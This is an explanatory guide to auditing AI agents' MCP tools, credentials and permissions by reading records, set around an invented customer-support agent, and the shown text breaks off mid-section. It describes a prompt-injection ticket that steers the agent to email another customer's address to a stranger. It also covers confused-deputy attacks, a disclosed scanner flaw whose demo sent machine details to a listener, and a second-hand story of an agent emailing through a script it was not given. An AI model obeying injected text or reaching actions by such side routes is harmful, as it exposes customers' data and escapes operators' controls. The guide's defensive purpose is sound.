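# Auditing the tools and permissions of deployed AI agents without attacking them

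## How an agent gets its tools and permissions

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that carries out the actions the model requests, which developers call the harness. The model only produces text, so it cannot open a file, look up a customer or send an email on its own. The harness offers it a set of tools, which are named functions, such as one that searches a database. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run that function with particular arguments. The harness then checks the call and runs it.

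What an agent can do depends only partly on its model. It also depends on lists of tools, settings in the harness and access rights in other systems, and these all exist as files, policies and records that an auditor can read. How much the auditor learns from each one depends on where it comes in the path of a request.

The running example is an invented company with a customer-support agent. Staff ask the agent to deal with tickets, and anyone who finds the support form can write one, so strangers can put text in front of the model. The agent gets its tools from a single server, a program that lists tools and runs them on request. The server declares, meaning it lists, seven tools: `read_ticket`, `search_customers`, `fetch_url` (which retrieves a web page), `send_email`, `issue_refund`, `delete_customer` and `export_customers`. The harness offers the model only the first five. The tools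 act through a service account, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person. This account has the rights to do everything the seven tools do except issue refunds.

### From a message to an executed call

Suppose a staff member types a request to answer the newest ticket. The harness has already gathered the tool definitions from the server. Each definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally states the arguments the tool accepts. The schema for `read_ticket` might require only a ticket number. The harness puts the definitions of the tools it offers into the model's input alongside the staff member's message.

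The model then generates a short piece of text in an agreed format, giving the name of a tool, here `read_ticket`, and a ticket number. Developers often say the model "calls" the tool, but it has only written a request, which the harness has yet to act on. According to the Model Context Protocol's overview for developers, the application intercepts the call, routes it to the right server, executes it and returns the result to the model as part of the conversation. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a harness they built around this separation between request and execution. It treats the model's output as a proposal, and the application hosting the model decides whether to authorise it. They claim no formal guarantee of safety, only that the design makes the agent's actions easier to govern and inspect.

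A proposed tool call may have to pass guards before it runs. A guard is anything that can stop the call, such as a person who has to approve it, a policy that refuses certain arguments or a filter on the text. The specification's page on tools, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications ask for confirmation. It requires neither, and leaves developers free to involve the user in whatever way they like. An operator therefore can't tell from an agent's use of the protocol whether anyone approves its emails before they go out.

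If the call gets through, the server runs it. The server usually has to send its own request to another system, such as the database that holds the tickets. That system checks the credential sent with the request (a password, key or token) and applies its own rules to decide whether the holder may do what the request asks. It can reject a call that the harness approved. The harness can also withhold a tool whose actions the credential permits, but any other program that holds the same credential still has those rights.

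The result goes back into the model's input and the cycle repeats. After receiving the ticket, the model may request a customer search, then an email. The Model Context Protocol recommends that harnesses also return execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and retry. One sentence from a member of staff can therefore set off a long series of calls that the person did not type and may not have foreseen.

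### Hosts, clients and servers

Many harnesses obtain their tools through the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Use of it has spread quickly. When the project released its revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) put downloads of its main software kits at close to half a billion a month. (Automated builds download such kits over and over, so the figure is no guide to the number of users.)

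The Model Context Protocol has three roles. The host is the application that connects the user to the model, and it does the work of the harness. It contains one or more clients, each of which communicates with exactly one server. The server is the program that lists tools and runs them. The protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and consent, and for keeping the full conversation. Servers are not supposed to have access to the whole conversation or to each other.

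That isolation is sensible, but it makes an agent harder to check. If one server supplies a tool that reads private records and another supplies a tool that sends email, neither server's developer can see the combination. It is visible only at the host, so a careful review of each server on its own could miss the risk that the two tools create together.

An MCP server can run locally or remotely. The client starts a local server as a process and, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies, exchanges messages with it over standard input and output, the channels a command-line program uses to read and print text. A remote server runs elsewhere, and the client sends it each message as an HTTP request to a single address, according to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026). The messages mean the same thing in both cases, but the two arrangements differ in who operates the server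 and who else can connect to it. A local server typically has one client, while a remote server typically has many.

"Local" describes where the program runs, not how far its effects extend. A process on an employee's laptop can delete a database on another continent if it holds a key to the company's cloud account.

The July revision also changed where tool permissions might be checked. Earlier versions opened a session with a handshake. Now each request is self-contained, and over HTTP it carries the tool's name in a header, which network equipment can process without opening the body of the request. According to Model Context Protocol, a gateway, a machine that the traffic passes through, can authorise calls based on those headers. An auditor who reads only the harness's configuration could miss such a check, or could assume there is one when nobody has installed it.

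### The credentials behind a call

MCP makes authorisation optional. For developers who support it, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out separate methods for local and remote servers. A local server takes its credentials from its environment, for instance from a variable set on the machine. A remote server uses OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person allow one program to act on their account with another without sharing the password. The client obtains an access token and attaches it to every request. The server returns the HTTP code 401 if the token is missing or invalid, and 403 if it is valid but carries too few rights.

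When a client acting on behalf of a user receives a 403, the specification recommends that it request a new token with wider rights. The agent may therefore have wider rights on Friday than an auditor found on Monday, even if its configuration has not changed.

Some operators skip authentication entirely. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 7,973 live remote MCP servers on the public internet. Of these, 3,233 (40.55%) exposed their tools to any client without requiring a credential. The rest were split almost evenly between OAuth and fixed keys or tokens. The 40% figure should not be read as a rate for production agents, because the researchers found the servers through search engines that index internet-facing machines, which miss servers inside company networks, and most of the open servers they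 sampled looked like tests or demonstrations. One exception belonged to a customer-records system its owner had meant for internal use. It let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records containing customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and physical addresses.

What a client can do through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server often depends on a different credential from the one that admits it to the server. MCP requires servers to accept only tokens issued for them, so a server that draws on another protected service needs a second credential for that service. Zhou and colleagues found this arrangement in 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that they could test in full. The Agentic AI Foundation, which publishes material on MCP, also notes that authorisation decisions often depend on trust between several systems and across organisations.

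An agent's permissions can therefore have two parts, what the agent may request from the server and what the server may request from the systems behind it. In the support example, the service account is the second credential. The customer database runs or refuses a search based on that account's rights, regardless of what the harness has approved.

### Instructions from strangers

These mechanisms all check which program is making a request. They do much less to establish whose wishes the program is acting on, and that gap is unusually easy to exploit in agents.

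Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a support ticket might complain about a late parcel, then tell the agent to look up another customer and email that customer's address to the ticket's writer. The staff member asked only for a reply to the ticket, but the model receives both the request and the ticket as text in the same input and may act on either. Jin and colleagues trace the problem to this blurring of data and instructions. They add that tools increase the possible harm, because a misled agent may change a file or move data between systems, while a misled chatbot only gives a bad answer.

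A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own rights on that person's behalf. It need not involve a language model. For example, a print service might be able to read every file on a shared computer and check only its own rights before printing. A user who cannot open the payroll file could then ask the service to print it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes another case that requires no misled model, involving MCP servers that act as go-betweens for an outside service. It shows how a malicious client can exploit the way these servers register clients and remember consent to obtain an authorisation code that the user never properly agreed to.

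The support agent is open to both problems. The ticket's author has no right to search the customer database, but the service account does. If the injected line works, the database receives a well-formed request from an account that is allowed to make it, and nothing in the request reveals that a stranger's ticket prompted it. The stranger then gets the address even though the access controls worked as configured. An operator therefore cannot conclude from a list of permissions alone, however accurate, that an agent is safe. The list is still worth having, because a stranger who takes over the model's choice of action is limited to the agent's tools and rights.

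### Reading and attacking

An operator can investigate such an agent with an audit or a red-team test. An auditor of the support agent would read the server's list of tools, the harness's settings, the access policy on the service account and the logs of past calls. A red-team tester would attack the agent by submitting a ticket with a hidden instruction in it and watching whether an email went out.

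Security work often needs both inspection of records and live probes. Zhou and colleagues, who studied login procedures rather than model behaviour, inspected recorded traffic for some flaws and sent controlled probes for others that only a live response could confirm. They found 325 flaws, with at least one in each of the 119 servers. The line between the two methods isn't always clear. Even to count servers, the researchers had to send each candidate a handshake request and wait for a reply, which is more intrusive than reading a file but much less so than an attack.

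For an agent already at work, with real customers in its database, reading comes first because it risks least. The questions then follow in an order that lets each draw on the answers before it:

1. Which tools do the agent's servers, configuration and registries declare?
2. Which of those does the harness offer to the model in a given session?
3. What do the agent's credentials permit, once every grant, denial, limit and condition has taken effect?
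4. Which offered tools would therefore work if the model called them, and what outcomes could a sequence of such calls reach, starting from something the agent reads?
5. Which tools has the agent in fact used?
6. Which of the reachable outcomes could an attacker bring about in practice, against this model and these guards?

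## What counts as a read-only audit

An auditor can answer the first five of these questions mostly by reading, but reading from a live system usually means sending requests, which can change things. Opening a settings page adds a log entry, asking a server for its list of tools can start a program, and looking up a ticket can mark it as seen. An operator who agrees to a "read-only" audit needs to know which of these changes the auditor may make.

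### Effects and intentions

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange messages, makes a similar distinction. Each request has a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit something for processing. The current standard, which the RFC Editor (2022) announced as RFC 9110, calls a method "safe" if its defined meaning is essentially read-only, so that the client neither requests nor expects any change on the server. GET is safe, but POST is not.

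A safe request can still have side effects. Most servers log every request, and the standard allows this even though the log could fill the disk and crash the server. It also allows for the fact that opening an advertisement may charge the advertiser's account. The client isn't accountable for these effects because it didn't ask for them.

That is a sensible way to assign blame, but it is too lenient for an audit. Suppose a web page has a link that deletes a record whenever anyone opens it. The standard requires the site's owner to disable such actions for safe methods, but the owner forgot, and a program that follows every link on the site opens this one. The program sent only safe requests and its developer did nothing wrong, but the record was still deleted. If an auditor did the same, the operator would be unlikely to consider the audit read-only.

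Read-only audits should therefore be defined by their effects. An audit is read-only if it sends no attack input and changes nothing in the audited system except the system's ordinary records of access. The audited system includes the harness, the servers, the machines they run on, and the services and data behind them.

Log lines and last-login dates are ordinary access records that don't change how the system treats the next request. If an account locks after five failed logins, an auditor who triggers the lock has changed how the system treats the next request, even if the cause was a mistyped password.

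Whether a step is read-only depends on its effects, which nobody knows for certain until afterwards. Before each step, the auditor therefore needs a good reason to expect no change, for example from the source code or from the person who runs the system. If something changes anyway, that part of the audit was not read-only, and the auditor should report it. Attack inputs are banned separately because of the same uncertainty. The model may ignore an instruction hidden in a ticket, so that nothing changes, but the auditor can't count on that in advance.

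### From reading files to sending attacks

An auditor of the support agent could take six kinds of action, listed here roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

Reading stored files comes first. The harness's configuration file names the server and perhaps the five tools it offers, and the service account's access policy may also exist as a file. These files show what the company set up, although the server's program may have changed since they were last edited. Opening a file changes nothing except perhaps its last-access time. The main risk is in the copies the auditor takes away, because configuration files can contain keys that anyone who has them can use.

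Some settings, such as the service account's current rights in a cloud provider's administration console, exist only inside a running service. Querying the console shows the current settings and adds an entry to the provider's log. Administrators can usually change settings in the console too, so the auditor should use a view-only account. If the operator has to create that account, it should do so openly, as a separate change, before the audit begins.

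A tool-list request goes to the MCP server and returns the tools the server currently declares. A server that predates the July revision may first open a session for the client. Under the revision, according to Model Context Protocol, the list no longer varies between connections. A client can request it immediately or first send an optional discovery request, which returns the server's supported versions and capabilities. If the server is remote and already running, this exchange normally leaves only log entries. The revision also lets clients, and in some cases machines between client and server, store a tool list for reuse, so the auditor should check that the list is current.

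A discovery request is a useful precaution with a local server of unknown age. Model Context Protocol recommends it because some older servers don't check for a completed handshake and could process a tool call sent in the new format under the old rules. A discovery request fails harmlessly on such a server.

The auditor can also query a policy engine, a program that applies written rules to decide whether a request may go ahead. If the engine can evaluate hypothetical requests, the auditor might check whether the service account may delete customer 4012's record, and no one has to attempt the deletion. This can reveal more than the text of a single policy, because the engine combines all the rules it holds. It is also a little riskier than listing tools, because the query names a real action on a real record. The auditor must be sure that the interface only evaluates requests and never passes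 them on. Even then, the query may set off an alert.

The next step is to make a real tool call that looks harmless, such as `read_ticket` on an old ticket. A successful call shows that the server, the credential and the database all accept it, which none of the earlier steps can prove. But the call's side effects depend on the tool's code. `read_ticket` might mark the ticket as seen and so stop the timer for a promised reply, and `fetch_url` sends a request to somebody else's website. The tool may also still be running after the server replies, because an optional MCP extension called Tasks lets a server answer a call with a reference to work that continues in the background.

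An attack input, such as a ticket with a hidden instruction, is the most intrusive of the six. Only this kind of test shows whether the model and its guards resist that particular attack, but it can change anything the agent can change. A misled model chooses the action, so the tester can't guarantee what it will do, although some researchers have called injected queries read-only.

An audit is generally read-only if it goes no further than policy questions and doesn't call tools. Up to that point, the auditor asks for information through interfaces that exist to provide it. A tool call runs the agent's own tools, so the auditor has to trust the code behind them. A tool call can still qualify as read-only if somebody has read the code and confirmed that it changes nothing. A request for the tool list can fail to qualify, because the client may first have to start the server.

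### Listing tools by running them

A client starts a local MCP server by running a command in its configuration, so an auditor has to run an unfamiliar server to get the tool list it reports. Model Context Protocol warns that local servers run with the same privileges as the client, so a malicious one could read or delete anything the client's user can.

Agent Scan, a tool from the security company Snyk, searches a machine for agents' configuration files, starts the local servers they name and checks their tool descriptions for threats such as prompt injection. Snyk now warns prominently in its documentation that scanning a configuration executes the commands in it.

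An earlier version of Agent Scan, 0.4.3, ran the configured commands without showing them or asking for consent, and it hid the servers' output by default. *Execute First, Ask Never* describes this flaw, which Santilli, its author, reported to Snyk, his former employer, in February 2026. To demonstrate it, he wrote a configuration whose supposed server was a one-line command. The command sent the machine's name, the user's name and the current directory to his listener, then exited with an error. The listener received the data, while Agent Scan reported only that it could not start the server. A developer who scanned a stranger's configuration to check whether it was safe would have run the stranger's command.

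A client could even run such a command more than once, because the protocol recommends restarting a local server that exits unexpectedly.

Snyk reproduced the behaviour but closed the report on 15 April as an accepted risk, comparing Agent Scan to its general command-line tool, which also executes code during scans. Santilli objected that the two tools do different jobs. The command-line tool runs build software to work out which components a project depends on. People use Agent Scan to decide whether a configuration is safe to run, so running it first defeats the purpose. Snyk reopened the report the next day and promised to ask before running servers, to show their output and to explain the risk.

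Snyk's documentation for version 0.4.16 still mentioned no prompt and listed hidden output as the default. By version 0.5.0, according to Snyk, Agent Scan prompted the user before starting each local server in an interactive run. The prompt shows the server's name, command and environment variables, with the variables' values concealed, and the scanner never starts a server that the user declines. Snyk later added advice to scan untrusted configurations inside a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or a disposable virtual machine. Automated pipelines have nobody to answer a prompt, so they need the flag `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`, which starts every server without asking.

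The consent prompt is a clear improvement, but consent does not make a scan read-only. Someone may agree to the scan's effects without understanding them, since it is hard to tell from a command that downloads and runs a package what the package does. Model Context Protocol's consent proposal, *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server*, also raises the concern that users get used to running any command labelled as an MCP server. The protocol's security guidance now requires clients that offer one-click installation to show the full command and get approval, and it recommends a sandbox.

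A scanner can also inspect a server's files and published descriptions without running it. In *Snyk scans your MCP servers by running them*, Chak argues for Bawbel, a competing scanner that works this way. Chak has a product to promote, but acknowledges that running servers, as Agent Scan does, is reasonable when the user already trusts them, and that reading alone misses behaviour that appears only when a server runs. Santilli also wants scanners to read by default and run servers only when the user chooses, although he accepts that getting a tool list normally means starting the server.

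Chak may give Agent Scan too much credit by claiming that it would catch a server that looks clean but secretly contacts an outsider while running. Snyk's documentation describes checks on skills (files of instructions for agents) and on tool names and descriptions, but doesn't mention monitoring network traffic. Going by the documentation, starting the server gives the auditor its current tool list but little knowledge of what else the program does.

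For an agent already in production, such as the support agent, it is often easier to read the server's tool definitions from the harness, which has already received them and may have kept a record. If there is no record, the auditor can start a copy of the server in a sandbox, without the company's credentials or access to its network. This changes nothing in the audited system, but the copy may fail to start or may declare fewer tools than the original. Starting a copy on the production machine is riskier, even if the code is trusted, because the startup routine might update a database that the running server is using.

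Connecting to remote servers requires care too. Snyk notes that Agent Scan sends them the headers set in the configuration, which can include the agent's own credentials. The protocol's security guidance also describes an attack in which a hostile server answers a request by demanding a login and gives the client a web address for login instructions. The address actually belongs to a service inside the client's own network. A client that follows it without checking may send a POST request that changes something there. An auditor can prevent this by connecting through a proxy that blocks internal addresses.

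### Registrations, disclosures and misleading names

Registering an OAuth client during an audit is not read-only. When a remote server requires OAuth and the auditor's client is not registered with it, many servers let the client register itself. The client sends some details, including the address to which the login service should return the user, and receives an identifier. The auditor may only want to look around, but the registration remains after the audit. Unlike a log entry, it changes what the system will accept, because a previously unknown client can now ask users for access.

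This side effect may become rarer. The July revision deprecates self-registration. In the replacement method, the client's identifier is the web address of a document that describes it, so the login service need not create a registration. The old method remains in Model Context Protocol for now, for compatibility. Under either method, completing the login produces a token and may store a decision to trust the client. An auditor who only wants to know how the login works can read the metadata that the server publishes for clients. To go further, the auditor can ask the operator for an existing client.

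Sending tool descriptions to an outside analysis service changes nothing in the audited system, so it satisfies the definition, but it discloses information. A description of `export_customers` might name an internal database or explain how the company stores its records. Agent Scan sends tool names and descriptions to Snyk for analysis, though Snyk states that it does not store the contents or results of tool calls. Santilli complained that version 0.4.3 did this without asking. His evidence was a rate-limit error from the analysis service, which proves that the scanner contacted the service but not what it sent, so Snyk's own documentation is better evidence. Chak points out that some regulated companies may not be allowed to share this material. The operator should decide whether to permit the disclosure separately from whether the audit is read-only.

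An auditor that is itself a language model is open to prompt injection from the tool descriptions it assesses. Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* describes an attack in which a server changes a tool's description after the user has approved it, and the model then follows the new text and leaks a private login key. An auditing model could be tricked in the same way if it could read files and send data out. The security vendor Snyk reports in a release note for its command-line tool that it made a container scanner more resistant to "potential prompt injection", although it mentions no actual attack.

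Whether an audit is read-only depends on the auditor's tools as well as the material it reads. A model that receives tool descriptions as plain text, with no tools or credentials of its own, can't change the audited system. It can still write a false report, for instance if a description leads it to declare the server safe, so someone should check its findings against the original text.

Finally, a tool's name may be misleading. A tool called `get_report` might create a new report each time and save it to a shared folder. The HTTP method doesn't help, because MCP over HTTP uses POST both to list tools and to call them. The new `Mcp-Method` header distinguishes the two, but its value is `tools/call` whether the call retrieves a ticket or deletes a customer. Developers can label a tool with `readOnlyHint`, but the label is only their own claim. The auditor therefore has to read the tool's code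 or look for changes that followed past calls. If neither is possible, the auditor should assume that the tool writes.

The table applies the definition to each action and gives a less intrusive way to learn the same thing, or most of it.

| Action | What it may change | Read-only? | Safer substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read configuration files and policies | A file's last-access time | Yes | Read copies with the keys removed |
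| Query an administrator's console | The access log | Yes | Use a view-only account, or ask the operator for an export |
| Request the tool list of a running remote server | The access log; a session on older servers; internal services, if a hostile server misdirects the client | Normally | Read the definitions that the harness has stored, or connect through a proxy that blocks internal addresses |
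| Start a local server to list its tools | Anything its program has the rights to change | No | Read its source code, or start a copy in a sandbox without credentials |
| Ask a policy engine about a hypothetical call | The access log; possibly an alert | Yes, if the interface only evaluates | Evaluate a copy of the policies elsewhere |
| Register an OAuth client | The list of clients that can request access | No | Read the published login metadata, or use an existing client |
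| Send tool descriptions to an outside service | Nothing, but it discloses them | Yes, but the operator must approve the disclosure | Analyse them on the operator's own machines |
| Give tool descriptions to a language model | Anything the model's own tools can change | Only if the model has no tools or credentials that could change the system | Supply plain text and have a person check the findings |
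| Call a tool that appears only to read | Whatever its code changes | Only if someone has checked the code | Examine logs of past calls |
| Send an attack input | Anything the agent can change | No | Attack a separate copy that holds invented data |

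## Declared tools: finding them and checking their descriptions

The audit begins with an inventory of the declared tools, which can omit some tools or describe them inaccurately. If the support company's auditor never learns of `export_customers`, nobody will check who can use it. If the auditor records `read_ticket` as read-only when its code also closes old tickets, later conclusions about what the agent can do will repeat the mistake.

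### Requesting the whole list

The current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, replaced the revision of 25 November 2025. Servers and harnesses don't all switch on release day. Support was still rolling out across Anthropic's own products when the company published *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) on the day of the July release. The rules for tool lists differ between the two revisions, so the auditor should note which one each server uses.

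A client gets the list by sending the server a `tools/list` request. A server with many tools may return them in pages, in which case every reply except the last includes a value named `nextCursor`. The client sends that value back to get the next page, and repeats this until a reply has no `nextCursor`. Model Context Protocol's *Pagination* (2026) lets the server choose the page size and forbids clients to read any meaning into the cursor. An empty string is a valid cursor, but several programming languages treat an empty string as false, so a script that only checks whether the cursor is "true" would stop before fetching the remaining pages.

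A script can also stop after one page because its author didn't know there were more. In the protocol's Ruby software kit, each call to the listing function returns a single page, according to the kit's guide, Model Context Protocol's *Pagination*. A script that made only one call would report no error, and its list would look plausible. Small servers have little reason to split their lists, but some servers are large. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers from a random sample of MCP's public registry. The median server had 8 tools and the largest had 300.

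The list may also be out of date. Each reply now includes how long, in milliseconds, the client may treat it as fresh. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls this a hint, and a server may change its tools before the time runs out. A client may also use an expired copy if it can't reach the server. Because clients store each page separately, a stored list can combine an old first page with a new second page, and a tool that moved between them may appear twice or not at all. An auditor who wants a consistent list should request it again from the beginning. Fetching the list twice and comparing the results is also worthwhile, because tools can change while the pages are arriving.

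Servers can announce that their tool list has changed, but the notice gives no details, so the client has to request the list again to see what is different. Under the current revision, only clients that have subscribed to these notices receive them. Sending them is recommended but not required, so a month without notices doesn't prove that nothing changed.

A server's tool list can also depend on the credential sent with the request. The July revision still allows this, although it no longer lets the list vary between connections, as Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) confirms. For example, a server might return only the tools that the caller has the right to use. If the support company's auditor logs in with a view-only account, the server might list `read_ticket` and `search_customers` and leave out the other five tools. The auditor therefore needs the list that the server returns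 for the agent's own credential. The harness may have that list on record.

The client can also remove tools from the list. A tool's definition can include instructions for copying certain arguments into the headers of a request. A client that connects over HTTP must discard any tool whose instructions break the protocol's rules, but a client that connects to a local server may ignore the instructions and keep the tool. An auditor should therefore save both the server's raw replies and the client's final list, along with the time, the server's address and the account name.

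The address matters because names may not be unique. Two servers can each have a tool called `search`, and two servers can have the same name.

### Tools that no server lists

Even complete replies from every MCP server may leave out much of what an agent can do. Many harnesses define their own tools, for instance to edit files or run commands, and no server lists these. Skills may come with scripts, so a new skill can give the agent a new ability without adding a tool to any list.

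An agent may also delegate work to sub-agents, which have their own tools. The main agent's list might then show a single tool for delegating tasks and none of the sub-agents' tools. Some harnesses load tools on demand. The model starts with a tool for searching a catalogue and receives other definitions only when a search finds them. The record of one session shows only the tools that session needed, so the auditor has to read the catalogue itself.

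A tool that runs commands is the hardest to inventory, because its single entry can cover almost any action. In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg suggests starting from an action the operator cares about, such as sending email, and listing every route to it. An agent without an email tool might still send email through a script that controls the machine's mail program, a browser already signed in to webmail, or a stored access token with rights to the mail service. Greenberg repeats a story from a conference about an agent that used such a script when its company had given it no email tool. The story is second-hand, but any agent with a shell and a mail program on the same machine could do this.

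The support agent's harness withholds `export_customers` from the model. But if the harness also had a built-in tool for running commands, and the machine held the database password, the model could export the customer data with a short script.

### When inventories disagree

An operator with many agents will probably use software to find them, and different products can give very different results. In *Going Deeper*, a blog post about Microsoft's administration tools, Trent (2026) describes what one reader found in three consoles for his tenant, the part of Microsoft's cloud reserved for his organisation. The page for connectors to Microsoft's Copilot assistant showed 122 MCP connections, while an AI security dashboard and the applications page of the security product Defender each showed 5 MCP servers.

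All three figures can be correct, because they count different things. The first console lists the connectors that are available or switched on for Copilot. Microsoft enables its own connectors by default, so the page can show a hundred connectors that hardly anyone uses. The other two list the servers that Defender has detected and classified, so they omit any server that Defender can't detect.

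Two consoles report the same figure of 5, but both depend on what Defender can detect, so their agreement is almost no extra evidence that the figure is correct.

Neither figure covers the whole organisation. Employees can add servers to the configuration files of programs on their own laptops, and a list of Copilot connectors won't include those. Trent points to another Defender product that can read such files for some agents on Windows and macOS. Microsoft's network software can log traffic to remote MCP servers but not to local ones. Trent recommends combining all these sources and removing duplicates, identifying each remote server by its address and each local one by its launch command plus its package or path.

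This is one reader's report, and Trent says the pattern occurs elsewhere but gives no figures. But the explanation doesn't depend on how common the pattern is. An operator who sees 122 in one console and 5 in another should first check what each one counts. Neither console here was counting tools, and a single server may have one tool or 300.

### Estimating what nobody has found

Combining sources gives a longer list but doesn't show how much is still missing. If two sources list the same kind of thing, the overlap between them can give a rough estimate of how much both missed.

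Suppose a company finds 60 agents by scanning configuration files and 50 by searching its network logs, and 30 of them appear in both. The company has found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different agents. How many agents did both searches miss?

Of the 50 agents in the logs, the scan had found 30, or 60%. If the scan is equally good at finding agents that are not in the logs, then it found 60% of all the agents. Its 60 agents are therefore 60% of about 100, which leaves about 20 that neither source has found. Written as a formula, with *n*₁ and *n*₂ for the number that each source finds, *m* for the number that both find and *N* for the total:

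*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in the next.

The weak point is the assumption that the scan does equally well on agents outside the logs. It amounts to saying that the two sources are independent, so that being in one makes an agent neither more nor less likely to be in the other. Real sources often break this rule. An IT department's own laptops tend to have both the scanning software and the network logging, while other machines may have neither. Suppose the company really has 200 agents, divided like this:

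| Where the agents run | Agents that exist | Found by the scan | Found in the logs | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops that IT manages | 50 | 40 | 35 | 28 |
| Other machines | 150 | 20 | 15 | 2 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 |

The totals for the two sources and their overlap are the same as before, so the formula still gives 100. But there are actually 200 agents, and 120 of them remain unseen instead of 20. The two sources overlap heavily because both are good at finding agents on managed laptops, but under the formula, heavy overlap implies that they have found most of the agents.

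If the company knows which machines IT manages, it can apply the formula to each group separately. This gives 40 × 35 / 28 = 50 for the managed laptops and 20 × 15 / 2 = 150 for the rest, both of which are correct. The second estimate is less reliable because it depends on only two agents in common. With three, it would fall to 100, and with one, it would rise to 300.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the scan mostly finds agents with local servers and the network logs mostly show agents with remote ones, because the two sources then overlap less than they would by chance. Poor matching has the same effect. If 5 of the 30 shared agents have different names in the two sources and nobody notices, the overlap drops to 25 and the estimate rises to 120.

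The estimate also assumes that the population doesn't change between the two searches, but some public servers disappear within days. It leaves out any agent that neither source could ever detect, such as one on a contractor's own computer away from the company's network. Since managed machines are usually easier for every product to detect, the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high. An operator could reasonably read "about 100" as "probably at least 100" and keep looking.

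None of this would work on the 122 connections and 5 servers. Available connectors and detected servers are not two samples of the same population, so their overlap has no useful meaning.

### Sorting tools by what they do

Anyone assessing a list of several hundred tools needs to sort it first. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sort 177,436 tools into three groups: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. The tools came from 19,388 public MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026 and collected from the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery.

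Perception tools made up 50.6% of the total, action tools 36.0% and reasoning tools 13.4%. When Stein weighted the tools by downloads, action tools made up 64.8% and perception tools 31.7%. Over the 16 months, action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% to 65%.

These figures don't show how agents use their tools. Stein had download counts for only 3,854 of the servers, and people may install a server without an agent ever calling its tools. The weighting also counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, so a package with 30 tools counts 30 times as much as a one-tool package with the same number of downloads, even if its users only need a single tool. Stein acknowledges that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. The study also leaves out the private tools that companies build for themselves.

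The labels are fairly reliable, but not reliable enough to settle the status of any one tool. Fourteen people each labelled 100 tools, and they agreed with the model 81% of the time according to the main text (a figure caption gives 78%). Stein's pipeline took the tools from the documents that developers publish with their code, not from running servers, so the count would be wrong if a developer forgot to mention a tool or later removed one.

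Stein's groups are still a useful first pass for an auditor. In the support example, the action tools `send_email`, `issue_refund` and `delete_customer` deserve attention first. Perception tools can also cause harm. `fetch_url` seems to belong with them because it retrieves a page, but the web address it requests could contain a customer's details, which the site's owner would receive.

Stein also separated narrow-purpose tools from general-purpose ones, such as those that control a web browser. General-purpose tools were 14.3% of the total but 45.4% of downloads. An auditor can learn little from even a perfectly accurate description of a general-purpose tool, because what it does depends almost entirely on how the model uses it.

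### Hints about behaviour

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets a server attach annotations to each tool, including four true-or-false ones that describe how the tool behaves. MCP also defines the value a client should assume when one of these four is missing. The last column shows how an honest developer might fill them in for `send_email`.

| Annotation | What "true" means | Assumed if missing | `send_email` |
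|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False | False |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True | False |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or systems | True | True |

The assumed values are pessimistic, so a client that follows them will treat a tool without annotations as one that might destroy data and contact outsiders. Clients vary in how strictly they do this, so an auditor can't assume that the harness will ask for confirmation before running such a tool.

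The `send_email` example also shows how little the annotations cover. Sending a message adds something without deleting anything, so "not destructive" is a fair label, even though the message could give a stranger the whole customer list. `openWorldHint` is even vaguer, since "outside" could mean outside the machine or outside the company.

The protocol's developers argued about whether such labels were worth having. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Another reviewer thought clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and requiring clients to treat it as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server. Without this rule, a malicious server could label a tool as read-only to avoid a confirmation prompt, then delete the user's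 files.

Many servers don't provide the hints. In the random sample from the registry, 1,626 of 2,766 tools (58.8%) had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that had any tools, 72 annotated all of them and 122 annotated none.

Where hints exist, they may not reflect much thought. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) recorded the annotations on 98,291 tools from remote servers in the official registry, without calling any of them. For 52.8% of the tools, the server marked the tool as read-only but also filled in `destructiveHint`, which has no meaning for a tool that changes nothing. Excluding one publisher lowers the share to 26.0%. A template or software kit might fill in such fields automatically, so an auditor shouldn't assume that someone considered each value. However, 76.7% of servers with several tools and at least one hint used more than one combination of values, so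 many developers do distinguish between their tools.

The hints are still useful if an auditor trusts warnings more than reassurances. A server's developer has little to gain by falsely labeling a tool as destructive, so an auditor can believe a warning unless there is evidence against it. A reassuring hint needs independent evidence, even on the operator's own servers, because an honest developer can forget to update a label.

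### Descriptions that don't match the code

The model chooses tools by their descriptions and can't see the code behind them. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often the descriptions don't match the code in public servers.

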